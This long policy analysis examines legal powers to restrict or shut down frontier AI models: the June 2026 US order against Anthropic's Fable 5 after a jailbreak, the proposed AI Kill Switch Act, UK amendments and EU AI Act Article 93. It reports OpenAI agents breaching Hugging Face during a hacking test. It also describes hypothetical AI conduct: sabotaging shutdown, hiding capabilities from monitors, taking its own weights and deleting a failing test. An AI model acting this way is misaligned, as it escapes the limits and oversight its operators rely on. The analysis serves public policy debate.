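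The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. LawAI thought a president might use the Act to make foreign sales of a model conditional on a safety evaluation. The Act is poorly suited to a danger that starts inside an American company's datacentre. Congress also excluded "informational materials" from the Act, and it is unclear whether this covers AI models.

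The Supreme Court has since read the Act more narrowly than President Trump did, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The Act expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions, so the ruling alone would not defeat an order cutting off a model's foreign customers. But it makes it riskier for a president to claim a large new power based on a general verb.

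The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress now defines very broadly. During the COVID-19 pandemic the government used it to get masks and ventilators made faster. In theory a president could order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model, but LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use. Section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", looks more practical. President Biden's order on sharing safety tests apparently relied on it, and it might also have supported a compulsory search of developers' records after the Hugging Face breach. But the authorisation that LawAI described ran only until September 2025, so any later use depends on Congress having renewed it.

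Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an off-switch. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the president may close or take over any device that emits radio waves within a very wide band of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. That wording arguably covers most servers and datacentres, but the president would have to argue that Congress agreed to the closure of a datacentre in a law about radio. LawAI reports that no president has used the power and doubts that courts would let one apply it to AI.

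Courts do stop officials from stretching old laws, but slowly. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, banned many evictions under a 1944 statute that gives fumigation and pest extermination as examples of what the agency may order. The Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021. The tariffs had also been in force for about a year when the Court ruled against them.

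### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told him that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern.

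The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government rang at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, relays a Politico account of three calls between senior officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and asked for more time and information, but would not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, pointed to a review of Amazon's findings by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, as proof.

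Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the restriction "until further notice" without explaining why it was necessary.

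The order did not formally restrict American customers. But it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, apart from permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In Breaking Defense's *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the administration must have known this was the company's only option. He had been using the model at five o'clock, and it was offline by eight.

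Two weeks of daily talks followed. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards came back first, though only for government-approved customers. The letter did not mention Fable 5, and The State of AI reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved customers or bring the licence requirement back. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

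### The security case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, publicly defended the order. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that officials also called the order a last resort.

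The worry was reasonable on its face. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards, so if those fail completely, anyone with an account has something like Mythos 5. On 12 June officials couldn't be sure whether the weakness in the safeguards was minor or the first sign of a serious one. Anthropic could tell them, but it had just released the product and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

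Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Outside testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that no company can probably make a model's safeguards perfectly resistant at present, and that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

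By 30 June Anthropic had disclosed that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how a flaw could be exploited. It reported that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but led to more refusals of harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

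These tests favour Anthropic, though Anthropic ran them, and its account is also the source for CAISI's opinion. They show that the bypass had not yet given anyone a new ability, but they cannot show what a more determined attacker might have gained from the same weakness. The NSA's review might settle that, but outsiders know of it only from officials' remarks.

Officials may also have had a second concern. Semafor reported that they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "diversion risks", the export-control term for a product reaching someone who was not supposed to have it. If this was the government's main worry, Anthropic's argument about the jailbreak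 answered only part of the case against it. The order did not mention this concern, however, so Anthropic could hardly have answered it.

### Fast to impose, hard to justify

Speed was the order's clearest success. The letter arrived four hours and 21 minutes after the 1 p.m. call that Anthropic's source described, and users lost access within another three to five hours. A power designed for AI could hardly have been much faster. Lifting the order took 18 days, although Sacks had said that the government wanted the models to return promptly.

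The legal basis was much weaker. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called it plausible but saw several gaps. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay that appeared after Bloomberg had published the letter, examines the problem more closely. Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

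Even if those provisions cover the two models, the department still has to show that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if it amounts to a release of the technology. A Fable 5 user sees answers but not the numerical weights that make up the model. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law did not cover it.

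The department could reply that a model's answers reveal the technology behind it. A rival can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a process called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds a close parallel in the rules for ordinary software, which exclude the code that a computer runs from deemed exports even though it can be reverse-engineered, with difficulty, into the code that a programmer wrote. Rozenshtein raises a second argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to build tools for a cyberattack. But Lutnick had restricted the models without naming any type of answer.

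The Biden administration had added model weights to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The rule would have been a more natural basis for protecting the weights from theft, though it would not have applied to ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

The order also fit the stated concern poorly. An American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not mention American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models, which could have stopped some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from doing so. A rule based on nationality makes more sense if officials feared diversion to China, but a worldwide ban is still very broad for that purpose.

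The letter Anthropic received gave no reasons for the order, and Anthropic said it had been given only verbal evidence. In a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what facts supported a finding of military-intelligence use, who had tested the model, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested an answer by 26 June. It would have been ordinary for an official to write down any of these answers before signing the order. Even after the controls ended, it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

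No court ruled on the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, the legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the department had gone beyond both the export statute and IEEPA. This was one of the few arguments open to it, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the general statute for challenging federal agencies. Legion dropped the case once it regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers.

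If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007), the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an appeal about refused arms export licences after the State Department announced it would end the refusals. An agency can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks, withdraw the order before a judge rules on it, and remain free to use the power again.

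The order also produced obligations that Congress never voted on. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list of its promises to the government includes early access to new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and much of it may be good policy, but the company made these promises while its two best products were off the market or had only just been cleared to return. In the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, which a developer had good reason to take seriously after 12 June.

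Anthropic's dispute with the administration made the export order harder to trust. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had banned federal agencies from using the company's products after a disagreement over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Sacks denied any connection, but Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that it "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta" even if the security concern was genuine. Without published evidence or a common standard for all developers, the public could not tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

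### What a purpose-made law would have changed

Rozenshtein thinks Congress needs to create a framework with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law would have fixed several defects in the June 2026 order without delaying it much.

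A law written for AI emergencies could have let the government restrict access to a model on a company's servers without treating a conversation as an export. It could also have offered milder measures that fit the danger. An official worried about Fable 5's safeguards could have ordered Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests, from Americans and foreigners alike, for 48 hours while CAISI tested the bypass. Most customers would not have noticed. The same law could have required a written statement of reasons, with any secret evidence in a separate annex for a judge, and set a test that Anthropic had to pass to get the order lifted. Under the export rules, Lutnick decided that the danger existed, issued the order and chose when to end it, which is the concentration of power that Rossiter's conditions were meant to prevent.

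The dispute over the evidence would have been harder to resolve through legislation. Anthropic concedes that neither companies nor governments have an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has begun to draft one that would score four things: how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The June bypass would score low on the first measure by Anthropic's tests, but a government relying on the NSA's review might have scored it higher. A statute can't make two sets of experts agree before a decision is needed. It can only set in advance who has the final word and what happens to the model in the meantime.

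A new law would not have covered everything that worried officials either. Shanahan expected open models with similar capabilities within a few months, and an order to one company cannot recall a model that anyone can download. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls drive buyers to foreign alternatives, while technical fixes never last. The first problem comes from the restriction itself, so foreign customers who lose a service overnight would have much the same reason to switch under a new law.

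An official with a grudge could also misuse a purpose-made power, and might do more damage with it because its legal basis would be secure. A duty to treat equally capable models alike would make misuse harder, but only if somebody outside the department could see the comparison. If Congress passed a shutdown law such as the AI Kill Switch Act, it would also have to stop officials from using the "is informed" letter for the same purpose. Otherwise, an official who found the new law's conditions inconvenient could send another letter instead.

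## Standing powers to restrict or shut down AI systems

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave that route open, because its text doesn't limit the export rules or any other older power. It would add a power written specifically to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Members of both houses of the British Parliament have also proposed a shutdown power, and the European Union has had one since August 2026. The US bill applies to the company that runs a model, the main British proposal applies to the datacentre, and the EU law applies to the market where the model is sold.

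### Which companies and systems the US bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud companies' prices. The bill applies to a company if it runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and other non-commercial uses.

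These thresholds exempt small firms, but money is an unreliable measure of danger. If the price of cloud computing halves, a training run that cost $150 million last year costs $75 million this year, and the bill no longer covers an equally capable new model. Read literally, the revenue test would not cover a model released in June 2026 until January 2027, because the model had no revenue in 2025. The bill would therefore miss the months in which people know least about how the model behaves. A court would probably avoid that result by treating all of a company's models as one technology, although the bill does not specify this.

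The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct such problems by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that. The factors the Secretary must consider include the burden on small firms, what the systems can do and how developers release the model weights. Yearly updates would help when consent given in advance becomes outdated, since the definitions could change with the technology without a new vote. However, they would also leave an official to decide which companies Congress meant the law to cover.

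### What would allow an order

The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment, by the system, of one of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
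- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Of the incidents the bill covers, only the kind defined by a death toll requires any harm. The bill's examples of loss of control are serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or gains access to its own weights without permission. But its general definition is much wider than RAND's, which requires potentially catastrophic consequences. The bill's definition could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished, because the assistant is pursuing a goal nobody intended. An official looking for a covered incident at a large developer could probably find one in most weeks. The main restraint would be the rule that the order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

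The trigger is also too narrow, because it applies only after an incident has happened. Suppose engineers discover that a public model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The Secretary could not order anything until somebody used it that way, because the model would not yet have killed anyone, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own.

The same problem arises with the jailbreak of Fable 5. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that Lieu and Moran cited the events of 12 June when they introduced the bill. But researchers had found the weakness, and nobody was known to have exploited it for harm, so it seems to fit none of the four kinds. The Commerce Department would still have had to rely on the export rules.

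### Whether the bill would have reached the July breach

The sponsors introduced the bill in light of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). However, the draft on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI admitted its role. Whoever wrote it had other dangers in mind, which may explain why it fits the breach badly.

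The main difficulty is that an incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability.

A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill describes red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still carrying out the test it had set, so the breach was part of "other structured testing", a term the bill does not define. Neither reading is absurd, so a judge would have to choose between them, possibly long after the attack was over.

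Some exclusion for testing is necessary because developers deliberately try to make models misbehave before release, and they would have a reason to test less if every success counted as a federal incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a test affects anyone who has not agreed to take part.

The bill also leaves unclear whether the Secretary could give orders about models that a company keeps to itself. PYMNTS reports that the agents ran on a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines a covered company by the technology it offers to others. On a narrow reading, the Secretary could give orders about Sol but not about the unreleased model. On a broad reading, OpenAI is a covered company because of its public products, and the Secretary could give it orders about any sufficiently expensive system it runs.

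The Secretary could settle that second question by rule, because the yearly updates include the definition of a covered company. The more serious gap is the exclusion for testing, which only Congress could change because the updates do not include the definition of a covered incident.

### The order and the company's duties

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, and all the officials serve under the same president. One official would both declare that the trigger had been met and issue the order, which Rossiter's conditions forbid.

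An order may require any proportionate action. The bill mentions suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, ending all user access, stopping inference (running a model to produce answers) and shutting the system down. After an incident involving a single customer, for example, the Secretary could have the company suspend only that customer.

Companies would need to build the means to do this in advance. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department must make rules requiring them to maintain all four capabilities. It must also consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing the model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Because the department only has to consider these measures, it could leave them out if short of time and require only an off-switch.

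The preparations may be worth more than the power to give orders, because they let companies carry out orders faster. In July, OpenAI overlooked one version of its model and shut it down six days after the rest. The bill does not mention training. The Secretary could argue that shutting down a system includes halting its training, but a company could reply that Congress listed inference and left training out. This dispute would matter in the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, where officials have 48 hours to halt a model's development.

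As soon as practicable, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit or inspection. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the finding that justified the order, and the actions ordered. The bill sets no deadline for that report and does not require anyone to publish it.

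The company has 48 hours after an order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no end date for an order, so an order lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court cancels it.

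Fines can reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general duties and $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could defy an order, pay the maximum fine and still take in more than it paid. A lawsuit by the Attorney General is a more serious threat to such a company, because a judge could order it to comply and punish it for contempt if it refused.

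The bill also excuses any violation caused by a technical defect, as long as the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form or a broken log, but the exception covers the whole bill, so it would apparently also excuse a company whose off-switch failed during an emergency and stayed broken for four weeks.

PolicyRisk (2026), a website that tracks legislation, listed eleven cosponsors for the bill by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed both chambers by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

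### Britain's last-resort clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed a British shutdown power in early June 2026, before the order against Fable 5 and the July breach. He proposed it as a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, transport and health. Sobel worked with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, along with one independent.

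*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have allowed ministers to make regulations empowering the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a datacentre or of an AI system running in one. Parliament would therefore have consented to an outline of the power, leaving ministers to fill in much of the rest.

The British minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. The minister could have acted before anyone died, but only after a first computer system had failed or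 been broken into. The minister could also have acted against people misusing an AI system as well as against a system acting alone. The US bill also allows an order before anyone dies, but it covers misuse less clearly because its four kinds of incident mostly concern how the system itself behaves.

The measures were blunter than the American ones because the clause mentioned only shutdown, and one datacentre may serve hospitals, banks and shops that have nothing to do with the dangerous system. The clause also covered only AI systems available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so it would have excluded a model that its developer was testing privately, as OpenAI was in July.

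A shutdown could also have failed to stop the danger if the model was running abroad. Sobel told the Commons that having datacentres in the UK allows the government to regulate them (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By the same reasoning, a minister could not switch off a datacentre in Texas, even if an AI system running there was attacking British hospitals.

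Sobel's clause did more than the US bill to prepare for an emergency. Datacentre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure channel open to the minister and take part in regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown they could restart only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The exercises are fairly close to the practice Scarry recommends, although engineers and officials would be the ones practising.

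The minister would have had to give Parliament the order and the reasons for it within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The public would therefore have learned the reasons while the order could still be in force. The US bill provides only for a report to Congress, with no deadline.

The clause made it a crime for operators to neglect their preparations, and let officials close premises or turn off systems if they suspected this offence. Anyone subject to such a measure could ask the High Court to cancel it, change it or award compensation. The clause did not provide the same right to challenge the shutdown order itself. An operator could presumably have sought ordinary judicial review of the order, in which a judge asks whether the minister acted lawfully and does not usually reconsider the decision from scratch.

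MPs debated the clause on 16 June but did not vote on it. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), they voted on three other amendments, rejected all of them and passed the bill at third reading without a formal vote.

### What the Lords and the government proposed

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called a shutdown power a "vital safety net" and a democratically accountable way to halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He stressed that ministers should use it only as a last resort. Other peers were still trying to find out what the bill covered. Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment, listed by UK Parliament on 14 August, to ask whether the bill's definition of a digital service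 included chatbots.

The government was seeking a different power, which does not mention AI but could affect it more. Under amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), a minister could direct an organisation that runs or supplies an essential service to stop using another company's products, or to disable or remove them. The minister could do this before any incident had occurred, but would have to believe that the products could create a risk to national security and that the direction was necessary and proportionate.

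A direction would bind the British user, so the supplier's location would not matter. If an American model used in British hospitals began to behave dangerously, the minister could order the hospitals to disconnect it without asking anyone in the United States to act. The model would keep running elsewhere and could still attack Britain from outside. But British hospitals would no longer depend on it, which shutting down British datacentres might not achieve.

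Ministers could use this power with considerable secrecy. They would normally have to consult both the user and the supplier, but could skip this if they thought consultation would harm national security. They could also forbid the user to reveal that the direction existed. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, compares the proposal with the law that Britain used to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. Under that law, the government had to publicly designate a supplier as a risk and send it a copy of the order. The new amendments would require neither. The minister would have to publish a notice naming the user that received the direction, but not the supplier, and could leave out anything that might harm national security. Liz Lloyd, the cyber security minister, defended the powers as a way to "act before a threat materialises, not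 just after the damage is done".

Parliament would have some control over which organisations can receive a direction, because both Houses would have to approve the regulations that list them. In an urgent case, a minister could make the regulations without prior approval, but they would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting long breaks when Parliament is away. The lapse would not undo anything already done under the regulations, so a hospital that received a direction on the third day might still be bound by it on the fortieth, even if Parliament had refused to approve the list.

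On 19 October the government proposed a further clause, on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as understanding how AI-related security incidents occur and preventing them from recurring, with the details left to later legislation and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it much more widely, as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

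Miller's *Cyber security*, an opinion column from late November, describes a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. None of these accounts mentions a power to shut anything down. They roughly agree on the subject and differ mainly on how far ministers could go to get information. MPs were also unsure what the clause would cover. When Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

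When investigators do not know whose system is attacking, as happened in July, a power to demand answers from foreign developers could save more time than a power to shut systems down. It would be hard to enforce, because a British minister cannot easily punish a company whose staff and servers are in California. Threatening to issue a direction to the company's British customers might be enough to persuade it to answer.

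In late November the bill was back in the Commons and not yet law. The Lords had added AI agents to it, which Miller links to the July breach. Miller's account of the bill at that stage does not include the last-resort power that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted.

### The power the EU already has

The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states approved in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models directly. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose abilities and reach could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July breach.

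Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This normally happens in steps. A panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and providers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider. If those are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of national representatives. It may also open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

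The Act sets no overall deadline for this process, which could take weeks or months. Under a rule borrowed from EU product law, a company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it. In the earlier example, where harm doubles every two days, the harm would grow 128-fold in those two weeks. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

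How fast the Commission could move also depends on an unsettled point in Article 93. The article lets the Commission demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission could therefore argue that in an emergency it may demand withdrawal without first meeting that condition. A provider would answer that the harshest measure cannot require less evidence than a milder one, and a court might well agree.

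A provider that ignores a "request" under the article risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $20 billion a year, the maximum would be $600 million, equal to 30 days of the heaviest American fines. The provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and must usually comply while it waits unless the court suspends the measure.

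Withdrawing a model from the EU market keeps it from European customers but leaves it running everywhere else. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's prototype in July. All three texts deal mainly with AI systems that companies offer to others, and least with systems that developers keep for themselves.

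| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Sobel amendment (UK) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of incident has occurred outside testing | Reasonable belief that AI has helped compromise an important computer system and that this poses a catastrophic risk | Breach of a provider's duties, or a systemic risk; no incident required |
| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State | European Commission |
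| Measures | Any proportionate action, from suspending one account to full shutdown | Shutdown of an AI system or a whole datacentre | Compliance measures, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Notice | No hearing before the order; report to Congress with no deadline | No hearing before the order; report to Parliament within 7 days | Normally at least 10 working days to respond; afterwards if urgent |
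| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days; appeals court within 60 days | Presumably judicial review; High Court can cancel enforcement measures and award compensation | General Court within 2 months |
| Expiry | None | None, but operators must complete a review before restarting | None |
| Status | No recorded vote by 5 October 2026 | Debated 16 June 2026, no vote | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

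### Would an off-switch work?

A shutdown order is useless if the company can no longer carry it out, because the system has escaped its control or because anyone can download the weights. The entrepreneur Nik Kairinos told TechRound that by the time a system needs switching off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed". He would keep shutdown as a last resort but not rely on it as the main safety strategy.

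Clement-Jones says much the same about last resorts, so they disagree less than it first appears. The better reply is that shutdown rules make companies prepare while they still control their systems. Lieu argued that AI systems must have a kill switch and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. His bill treats interference with a shutdown instruction as an incident in itself, so the Secretary could act at the first sign of resistance without waiting for deaths. That helps if a company delays or a system has only begun to escape, but it does little once a system has copied itself elsewhere.

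A working kill switch is also a weakness, because an attacker might use it. In the debate on Sobel's clause, another MP described how Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, which could have let someone stop their public transport. The secure channel in Sobel's clause was presumably meant to prevent such a takeover, but a channel that can turn off a datacentre would be an attractive target for a hostile state.

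For countries that buy most of their AI abroad, a more immediate danger is that a foreign company or government will cut off their access. In the same debate, Onwurah asked how the government would protect its digital plans from decisions by foreign companies or states, and gave the withdrawal of Fable 5 four days earlier as her example. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* makes the related objection that British firms also need to reduce their reliance on foreign technology. A country that relies on American models would remain exposed to an American order whatever its own law said, though neither point is an argument against a British shutdown power.

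### Misuse

An official could also use these powers for political ends. Under the US bill, a Secretary who disliked a company could point to some minor unintended behaviour, call it loss of control and order a shutdown. The same Secretary would then decide the company's petition while its customers moved to a competitor. A judge could enforce the proportionality requirement, but possibly only weeks later.

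The sponsors defend the bill by comparing it with current practice, such as the order against Fable 5, which had a doubtful legal basis and no stated reasons. The bill would require a finding of a specific kind of incident, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and access to a court. These requirements would make officials more accountable, though the improvement would be larger if the bill also barred them from using the existing route or required someone outside the administration to confirm the incident.

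In Britain, the supplier directions raise more concern about misuse than Sobel's clause does. A government could end a foreign company's business with British hospitals without telling the public which company or why. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* finds that the amendments give more power to the executive than to those who scrutinise it. A secret direction may sometimes be justified, for instance if publicity would reveal how the intelligence services learned of a threat. But voters would have little to judge it by, since the annual report to Parliament would contain mostly numbers.

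### A false sense of safety

People may also think a shutdown law has dealt with the danger. Companies could release riskier models because an off-switch exists, and legislators could put off harder questions about which models anyone should build. Moran, defending the bill, assumes that development will continue: "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should." The sponsors think an off-switch makes that progress more acceptable, but critics who think the switch might fail would worry about that confidence.

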